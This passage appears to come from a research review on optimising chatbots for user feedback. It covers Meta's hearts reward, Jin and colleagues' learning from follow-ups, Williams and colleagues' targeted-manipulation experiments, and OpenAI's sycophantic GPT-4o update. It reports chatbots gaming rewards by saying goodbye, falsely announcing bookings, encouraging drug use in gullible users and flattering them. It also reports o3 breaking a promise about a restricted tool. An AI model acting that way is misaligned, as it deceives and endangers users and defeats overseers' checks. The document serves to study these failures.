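The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with three rewards. One reward model predicted hearts, and the other two had learned from annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. In outline, training maximised

0.7 · E(helpfulness) + 0.3 · E(safety) + w · E(predicted hearts) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Each average covered a separate set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored highest on that set's reward. Being helpful therefore did not directly raise a reply's score for prompts in the hearts set.

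The researchers trained three versions that differed only in w, the weight on hearts, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase is well established. The 9.7 per cent increase amounts to about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one user may have sent many.

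Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. The loss was slight at the lower weight, where the gap of 0.07 points implies that annotators would prefer the reply of the version trained without hearts about 52 per cent of the time. It was noticeable at the higher weight, where the gap of 0.25 points implies about 56 per cent.

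The drop in helpfulness is surprising because the researchers found that predicted hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. They explain that a fixed amount of optimisation is split among all the rewards, so more weight on hearts leaves less for helpfulness. The version with no weight on hearts was trained only for helpfulness and safety. The comparison therefore shows how much helpfulness Meta lost by adding hearts to the training, but not that the chatbot became less helpful than it was before training.

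Rewarding hearts conflicted more directly with safety. Users seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the classifier penalised even justified refusals. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate, which it did only partly (see the violation rates in the table).

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while the length of its replies hardly changed. One reply that the classifier scored highly ends "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." The user whose friend has gone silent might well leave a heart on that sentence, but it would not help them decide whether to write to the friend again.

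### The chatbot that said goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. For example, when a user greeted it, the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, it said "Bye!" each time.

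Han and colleagues saw this repetition only at the higher weight, and they report no visible reward hacking in the version with the lower weight. But even that version said "bye" almost three times as often as the one trained without hearts. Both versions trained on hearts also asked only about half as many questions at the end of their replies. The lower weight evidently prevented the repetition but not the tendency to close conversations.

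Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. At the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" was about 2 percentage points higher. If each of these extra replies received hearts at twice the average rate, the overall rate would have risen by about 2 per cent, not 28 per cent. Farewells without that word would explain some more of the increase, but most of it probably came from the warmer tone.

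The classifier was right about what users would do. Predicted and real hearts rose together, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score eventually fell as the proxy score rose. A company that judged this A/B test by hearts alone would therefore have chosen the version with the most goodbyes. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because it would predict hearts for goodbyes even more reliably.

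Other rewards have pushed chatbots the opposite way. Jaques and colleagues' chatbot asked a question in every reply when trained without a KL penalty, and Pang and colleagues got more controversial messages when they selected for any reply from the user. A reward for continuation would penalise the farewells that a reward for hearts encourages, so the direction of drift depends on when in a conversation users tend to give the signal. More farewells and fewer questions should make conversations shorter, although Han and colleagues did not report conversation length.

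Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback also carries risks, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. For Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to select examples for fine-tuning. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

Han and colleagues tried several weights and found this a practical way to limit the hack. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would replace the weight with a constraint.

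### Does a warmer tone cost accuracy?

The hearts reward mainly changed the chatbot's tone, and Han and colleagues did not report whether its answers became less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied the effect of tone directly. They collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and resistance to disinformation.

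On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and about 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 9 points on each of the four tests.

The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not necessarily cause the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models' shorter replies also explained little of the increase. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, all but the smallest warm model did about as well as before, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

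In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes the drop in accuracy. They argue that the experiment needed a neutral comparison, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies and another used warm rewrites. Accuracy on the tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine fell by an average of about 6 percentage points with either version.

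Both results may be right, because they concern models of different sizes. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold fine-tuning only on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Fine-tuning on unsuitable conversations may harm small models whatever the tone of the replies, while larger models may lose accuracy mainly when the replies are warm.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset from material that resembled their tests. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers about mathematics, firm replies to mistaken users and warm replies to people in distress. Accuracy on the same three tests now changed little with either version.

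Warmth still reduced honesty. Shi and colleagues measured whether a model would contradict its own beliefs when a prompt pressured it. After warm training, the three models' honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 percentage points. They were also lower than the scores of models trained on the same user messages with replies in a varied tone. This is better evidence against indiscriminate warmth than against warmth itself, because the varied replies also showed the model how to correct a mistaken user.

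All of these experiments fine-tuned models on example replies, whereas Meta used a reward. The closest comparison to Meta's method is a single run in which Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a 7-billion-parameter model more empathetic. The model's score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, and its accuracy on medical questions rose slightly, but its factual recall fell from 35 to 29 per cent and its honesty score from 26 to 20 per cent. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer who rewards warmth should measure accuracy and honesty separately.

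Making a chatbot less sycophantic can also make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing the models to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also failed more often to offer validation when it was appropriate.

### Learning from what users write back

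A heart shows that a user liked something, but it can't show what they liked or ask for something better. Written replies contain more information and are far more common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with a correction, a complaint or more detail in 26.5 per cent of messages, and expressed praise in only 1.25 per cent.

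Jin and colleagues used these follow-ups to improve the replies that had prompted them. For example, if the chatbot advises a user to send their friend a short message, the user might answer that they have already sent two. A model then rewrites the advice in light of this answer, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies without fitting a separate reward model to them. For each pair, it maximises

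log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x,u) / π_ref(y⁺|x,u) ) − log( π(y⁻|x,u) / π_ref(y⁻|x,u) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ the original reply, x the conversation, and u a model-written summary of the user's preferences, based on their past conversations. The policy in training is π, the frozen starting model is π_ref, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with each reward replaced by β times a log-ratio of probabilities. The substitution follows from the formula for the tilted policy, because the log Z term is the same for both replies and cancels.

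Many messages have no useful follow-up. For each of these, the chatbot wrote 64 replies, and an existing reward model scored them using the summary of the user's preferences. Training then favoured the highest-scoring reply over the lowest.

To test the results, Jin and colleagues set aside recent conversations from 100 users. They used OpenAI's o3 model to predict, from each user's earlier conversations, whether that user would prefer the new reply or ChatGPT's original one.

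| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's follow-up | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's follow-up | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's preferences | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's preferences | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on information about the user. Using the follow-ups added 5.7 points to the result of rewriting alone, and using summaries of users' preferences added 3.4 points to the result of the generic reward model. In a study of ten people, participants preferred the two trained chatbots' replies to the untrained model's in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of comparisons. The study did not compare these chatbots with the versions trained without information about the user, so the evidence that this information helps comes from the AI judge.

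The quality of the feedback also mattered. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain in one comparison fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The need for filtering may help explain why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that training on users' feedback had mixed results. The method is also still subject to the biases of conventional reward models, since it uses one to filter the feedback.

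Written feedback can improve correctness as well as style. In a separate experiment, simulated users told the model which step of a mathematical solution seemed wrong, without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. However, the simulated users could identify the errors because human annotators had already marked them. Someone who asks for advice about a friendship doesn't have the errors marked for them, and may object to the part that is right.

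The WildChat users also seem to have wanted a different tone from the one that hearts encouraged at Meta. Judging by a model's summaries, 84.5 per cent of a sample of 5,000 preferred serious, formal replies and 4.9 per cent preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. The two products may attract different people, so this doesn't show that Meta's users disliked the cheerful version. But hearts come mostly from emotional conversations and farewells, and a reward based on them can change the chatbot's tone for everyone else.

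Jin and colleagues did not test whether their chatbots agreed with users who were wrong. Adapting to a person's preferences could make such agreement more likely. In the Meta study discussed earlier, a short profile of the user had this effect.

This research trained chatbots on previously recorded conversations, so the chatbots could not affect what users wrote. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a deployed chatbot that keeps learning from its own conversations. Such a chatbot would also influence the feedback that trains it.

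## How a model can learn to influence the users who rate it

A chatbot that keeps learning from its own conversations can get higher ratings by improving its replies or by changing the people who rate them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same two options for a news recommender whose score depends on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can learn what its readers like, or it can make its readership easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes.

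### The argument for an incentive to influence users

The argument that ordinary training can reward such influence has three premises:

1. Training makes replies that earn more reward more common.
2. The reward depends on the user's mood, beliefs and preferences as well as on the reply.
3. Replies can change the user's mood, beliefs and preferences.

A reply can therefore earn reward by making the user more generous in their ratings, and training will then make such replies more common, even if the chatbot has no plan to influence anyone. Suppose "You deserve better friends than that" makes the user angrier with their silent friend. An angrier user is more pleased by a reply that takes their side, so the anger the sentence causes also raises the user's approval of it.

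There is good evidence that rewards depend on the user's state. At Meta, for example, Nie and colleagues found that users' signals reflected their mood earlier in the conversation. There is also evidence that chatbots can change what people choose without losing their approval. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, although their odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold.

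The premise about training needs qualifying, because an incentive can exist without affecting what a model learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the learner's score, "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner does pick it up. The argument above shows only that the incentive is present.

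### Whether training on single replies is enough

Most preference training treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, so a reply gets no credit for making the user easier to please later. A model could still learn to influence the users who rate it, because some influence affects the rating of the same reply.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially values a conspiracy message at −100. Receiving one converts him, and he then values each further conspiracy message at +100. A system that sends none receives a reward of 0.

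| Conspiracy messages sent | Total, if Bob's view before each message counts | Total, if Bob's view at the end counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 |

If Bob's view before each message is the one that counts, influencing him becomes worthwhile only from the third message. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change in only one way, and irreversibly. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, influencing the person becomes the best policy once training counts rewards far enough into the future.

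Users rate a reply after reading it, so even the first message can get a higher rating by influencing their view. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this case because its raters also judge replies after reading them. Training on single replies is therefore enough to reward flattery, false authority and hiding bad news, all of which can improve the rating of the reply that contains them. Such training removes only the incentive to influence users in preparation for later ratings.

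Optimizing over a longer horizon can reduce some kinds of influence. Clickbait makes the next click more likely but erodes the user's trust, and a system that optimizes only for the next click doesn't take that loss into account. But Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

The incentive to prepare users for later ratings can also return through another part of the development process. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which one action earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. They set their learning algorithms to maximize only the current round's score, so the algorithms should always have taken the half point, and ordinary algorithms did. The researchers then added an outer program that repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with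 copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often gave up the half point and so avoided the loss in the next round.

A company that trains on single replies but chooses between versions by their thirty-day retention runs a similar outer selection, although with far fewer candidates. Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed the test in three of five runs even without an outer program. It tended to repeat its last action, so it credited the patient action with points that came from the previous round.

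Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from its own earlier influence. The rotation removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the game but did not work well in a simulated news service, where the outer program made recommenders more accurate and also changed readers' interests more.

Developers can't forbid all influence, because some is welcome, such as persuading the user to call a friend. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing views should count. Using only the person's initial view can entrench it, even if they would have come to question it. Allowing only influence that every version of the person would accept can leave the model no option but to do nothing. Each of the eight either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

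### Training on thumbs from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would pursue the incentive. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps until the reward stopped rising:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, in conversations that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had begun.
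2. A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. The researchers trained the chatbot on these examples and returned to the first step with the new version.

The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs because it needs only a reply and a label. Direct preference optimisation, described in the previous section, needs two replies to the same message. KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It starts from what *MR-Align* (2025) calls the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began:

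r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

With π, π_ref and σ as in direct preference optimisation, the loss for each example is

thumbs up: w₊ · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z) ) ]

thumbs down: w₋ · [ 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) ]

where the weights w₊ and w₋ let developers balance unequal numbers of thumbs. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, averaged over many prompts. Training lowers the loss by making replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely, relative to how far the policy has moved overall. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method did as well as or better than methods based on paired preferences.

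Williams and colleagues built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

| Setting | Chatbot replies per conversation | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | 2 | Wants a ticket or a table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Announce a successful booking, talk the user out of booking, or ignore the failure |
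| Advice on actions | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, but will enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | 1 | Asks a question that reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Before training, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic, apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the share of harmful replies to susceptible users reached 100 per cent. When a transplant patient in one test asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, the trained chatbot answered that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference. Training also greatly increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models,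 including one with 27 billion parameters.

These results support different parts of the argument. In therapy talk and politics, the simulated users already wanted agreement, so the chatbot learned an extreme form of sycophancy without changing anyone's preferences. The booking results are better evidence of influence, because the chatbot earned its ratings by giving users a false belief. The results on advice about actions come closest to supporting the full argument, because the chatbot changed what users did, which raised their later ratings. However, the researchers assumed that harmful actions turn out to be pleasant, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

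### Why targeting survives when few users are gameable

A user is gameable if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful or deceptive means. Anyone may be gameable when they can't check a claim, as in the booking setting. In conversations like therapy, many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. A profile at the start of each conversation described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

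Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while treating everyone else normally. The researchers showed this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who asks for help after shouting at his staff and his wife. When Mateo was independent, the chatbot suggested that he explore the causes of his anger. When he thought its advice was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were "weak and incompetent".

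To see why rarity offers so little protection, let s be the share of gameable users. The expected reward is

s · E(reward from gameable users) + (1 − s) · E(reward from other users)

If the profile shows which kind of user is present, the chatbot can choose its replies to each group separately. The best replies to gameable users are then the same whether s is 0.5 or 0.02. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because the formula for the tilted policy doesn't depend on how common each kind of conversation is. A small s does slow learning, because gameable users contribute fewer examples. In a blog post of the same title, the researchers argue that the number of these examples therefore matters more than their share. If s is 0.02, ten million rated conversations would still include 200,000 with gameable users.

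The rarity of gameable users matters when the signs that identify them are ambiguous. Suppose encouraging a harmful plan raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, encouragement raises the average rating only when more than 60 per cent of them are gameable. Suppose also that 90 per cent of gameable users, and 1 per cent of others, have a profile that mentions complete trust in the chatbot. If 2 per cent of all users are gameable, then 65 per cent of those with this profile are, so encouraging them raises their average rating. If only 0.2 per cent of all users are gameable, then 15 per cent of those with this profile are, and encouraging them lowers it.

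In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues made half the users gameable and tested whether the chatbot could identify them from weaker signs. When gameable users differed only in liking red instead of blue, the chatbot learned to target them faster than when profiles described users as gullible or independent. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. When the conversations opened identically and only users' later messages could reveal the difference, 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of conversations with other users. The chatbot could therefore learn whom to target from the conversation, but it also harmed some users who would not reward it.

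In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) say that targeting depends partly on how easily the model can identify susceptible users. A chatbot with memory has more information for identifying them. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll warns that any information a model has about specific users can help it exploit their weaknesses. Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about them as individuals, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters in general.

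### Why safety data and filtering did not solve the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of harmless behaviour from two public datasets to each round of training. This helped little, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. One likely reason is that they came from other kinds of conversation, so they didn't teach the model how to respond to a user who asks for encouragement to gamble and rewards the model for giving it.

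The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a longer list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In some runs, they also used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best across the settings.

In therapy and political conversations, the judge caught most harmful replies, but the chatbot learned from the replies that passed. If users rate a slightly indulgent reply above a firm one, and the judge passes both, training makes the chatbot more indulgent. The next round then produces more indulgent replies, and the chatbot eventually writes worse replies than any it was trained on. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Removing only clearly harmful examples therefore isn't enough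 if the remaining examples all encourage the same harmful behavior.

In the other two settings, the judge often missed the harm. Filtering stopped the booking chatbot from announcing bookings it hadn't made, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all. For example, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding an error was deceptive. Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive for a subtler one.

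### Why standard tests missed the change

To see whether ordinary safety tests would detect a chatbot that encourages theft or drug use, Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test of toxic language. The sycophancy tests measure whether a user's stated opinion changes the model's answers to quiz questions or its feedback on a piece of work. Higher scores are worse.

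| Version of the chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

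The version that targeted 2 per cent of users scored slightly better than the original model on all three tests. As argued earlier, this is expected because the test questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data brought all three scores below the original model's, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful plans in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on these tests would have been falsely reassured.

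A judge model could detect the more blatant behaviour if it saw conversations like those used in training, but outside testers don't usually have access to those conversations. In the discussion below the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding a gameable user's traits to the test questions would raise the scores considerably, but they had not tried it.

The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When the researchers asked the trained model to explain its motives before answering, it occasionally wrote about exploiting the user. More often it wrote that the harmful advice was good for them. In one case the prompt said thousands of doctors were certain the user would die after taking methamphetamine, and the model wrote that the doctors were wrong. Training had never involved written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded these justifications. However,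 the researchers had to prompt the model forcefully to state its motives, and its answers may not reflect how it chose its replies.

### Evidence from longer conversations, real people and stronger models

The study shows that a common kind of feedback can teach a chatbot to deceive and target users, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real products. Its simulated users consistently rewarded harm, the booking tool always failed, and the models were small even at the time. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two steps. The researchers concluded that their method was too weak to learn from longer conversations, so this result is weak evidence about their effect.

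Later methods may overcome this weakness. *UserRL* (2025) gives each turn in a conversation its own reward, and in one variant a turn also receives credit for later rewards:

credit for turn t = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + …

With this rule, the first conspiracy message to Bob would earn −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) in a very long conversation, which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5. Crediting a message with later rewards can restore the incentive that training on single replies removes.

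*EIBench* (2026) bases part of the reward on how each reply changes a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the chatbot. This may suit someone in distress, but it could also reward the chatbot for soothing a worry that the person needs to act on. Carroll and colleagues describe such a case, in which an assistant learns that calming a user's concerns about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well.

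Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF can lead models to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. This is the closest result with real people, and Williams and colleagues cite it in support of their own. The evaluators had less at stake than someone asking about drugs or medicine, and the model couldn't tailor its deception to an individual's history. The study is good evidence that models can learn to mislead real raters as well as simulated ones, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot would learn to single out vulnerable people.

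For stronger models, the most relevant evidence concerns automated graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. A model that follows its developers' wishes and one that seeks its grader's reward behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers created a conflict. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences.

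In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, while the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Comparing the two copies matters because any set of documents about honesty might make a model more honest. The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn reward. OpenAI's post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a test where the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports.

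This result shows that further training can make a capable model more responsive to its apparent grader. It doesn't replicate the user-feedback experiments, because catering to a grader is different from changing the grader's mind. If the model treated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the same way, it might use what it had already learned about people to adapt to a user's weaknesses, without first learning by trial and error which replies that user rewards. It is uncertain whether this would happen in conversation. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about its grader in tasks that resemble its training, yet rely on simpler habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat.

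## Choosing which model to release by user metrics: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can optimise a chatbot for users' reactions without training on them, by building several versions, trying each on some of its users and releasing the one that gets the best reactions. The outer program in Krueger and colleagues' game worked in a similar way. The best-documented case in a consumer product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model.

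### Why an A/B test is a step of optimisation

Choosing between versions resembles best-of-N sampling, except that the company picks a whole chatbot instead of a single reply. Suppose it has five candidates and releases the one with the highest score on a user metric, such as the share of people who come back the next day. Measure the metric and quality in standard deviations from the average candidate, and assume they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A candidate that scores m on the metric then has an expected quality of ρm. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16, so

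expected quality of the winner = 1.16 · ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the company gains 0.58 standard deviations of quality over a random choice, but if ρ is −0.3, it loses 0.35.

The sign of ρ can depend on how the company chose its finalists. Suppose users like a chatbot both for its competence, C, and for its flattery, F, so that the metric is C + F, while quality is C − F. If competence and flattery vary independently among the candidates, then

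ρ = (Var C − Var F) / (Var C + Var F)

Early candidates may differ widely in competence. If Var C is four times Var F, ρ is 0.6 and the metric is a good guide. If the company then discards all but the most competent, the remaining candidates may be so alike in competence that Var C is only half of Var F. ρ is then −0.33, and picking the users' favourite of five lowers expected quality by 0.39 standard deviations. The screening was still worthwhile because it removed incompetent candidates, but it left flattery as the main difference users respond to.

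However, a single A/B test is unlikely to make a sound chatbot sycophantic. Choosing between five candidates provides at most 2.3 bits of information, and deciding whether to release a single update provides at most one, whereas reinforcement learning scores thousands of replies. Selection also can't create a behaviour that none of the candidates has, and noise weakens its effect. If half the variation in the measured scores is noise, the winner's expected quality falls from 1.16ρ to 0.82ρ.

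Repeated tests have more effect. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. If a company ran five rounds of tests, each with five new candidates built from the previous winner, and the spread and correlation stayed the same, quality would change by a total of 5.8ρ standard deviations, which is a loss of 1.7 when ρ is −0.3. Weak selection also matters more if the candidates have already learned to flatter users in training, because the released model will then be flattering unless the test screens that out.

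### How OpenAI came to release the update

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the release. The company wrote that it had meant to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, but had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published a fuller account, on which most later discussion relies.

According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

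OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model. Offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it.

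OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions. It chose to launch the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and completed the release on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

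### What OpenAI established and what it thought likely

OpenAI knows firsthand what it added to the training, how the tests came out, what the testers said and why it launched the update, but its explanation of the sycophancy is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have played a part. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and it thought that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

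The explanation is coherent, because changes that are harmless one at a time can do harm together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering reply by 0.6 points. Engineers who tested each signal separately would have approved both, because the honest reply would still have led by 0.4 points in each test. With both signals added, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points.

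To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward, and with other combinations of the changes, and compare the results. Neither account reports such a comparison or the weight given to the thumbs reward. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a July podcast from OpenAI (2025) that the company trains the model to reply in ways that would elicit more thumbs-up, and that this can make it more sycophantic if the balance is wrong. Meta's experiment with hearts makes this mechanism more credible, since a modest weight on a similar reaction changed that chatbot's tone. The thumbs reward probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

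The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because it measured much the same thing. A chatbot trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them in a test, so a good result shows that the training worked but not whether thumbs-up were the right thing to train for.

A larger test might not have helped. Chen said a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and many ordinary users had not noticed it. If he is right, the small test may have measured the average user's immediate reaction quite accurately. The complaints came from people paying closer attention, whose reactions have little effect on an average.

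Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argued the same week that the episode was much more than a problem of training method. Later reporting on how OpenAI chose the update supports this view.

### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among colleagues who judged a system by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

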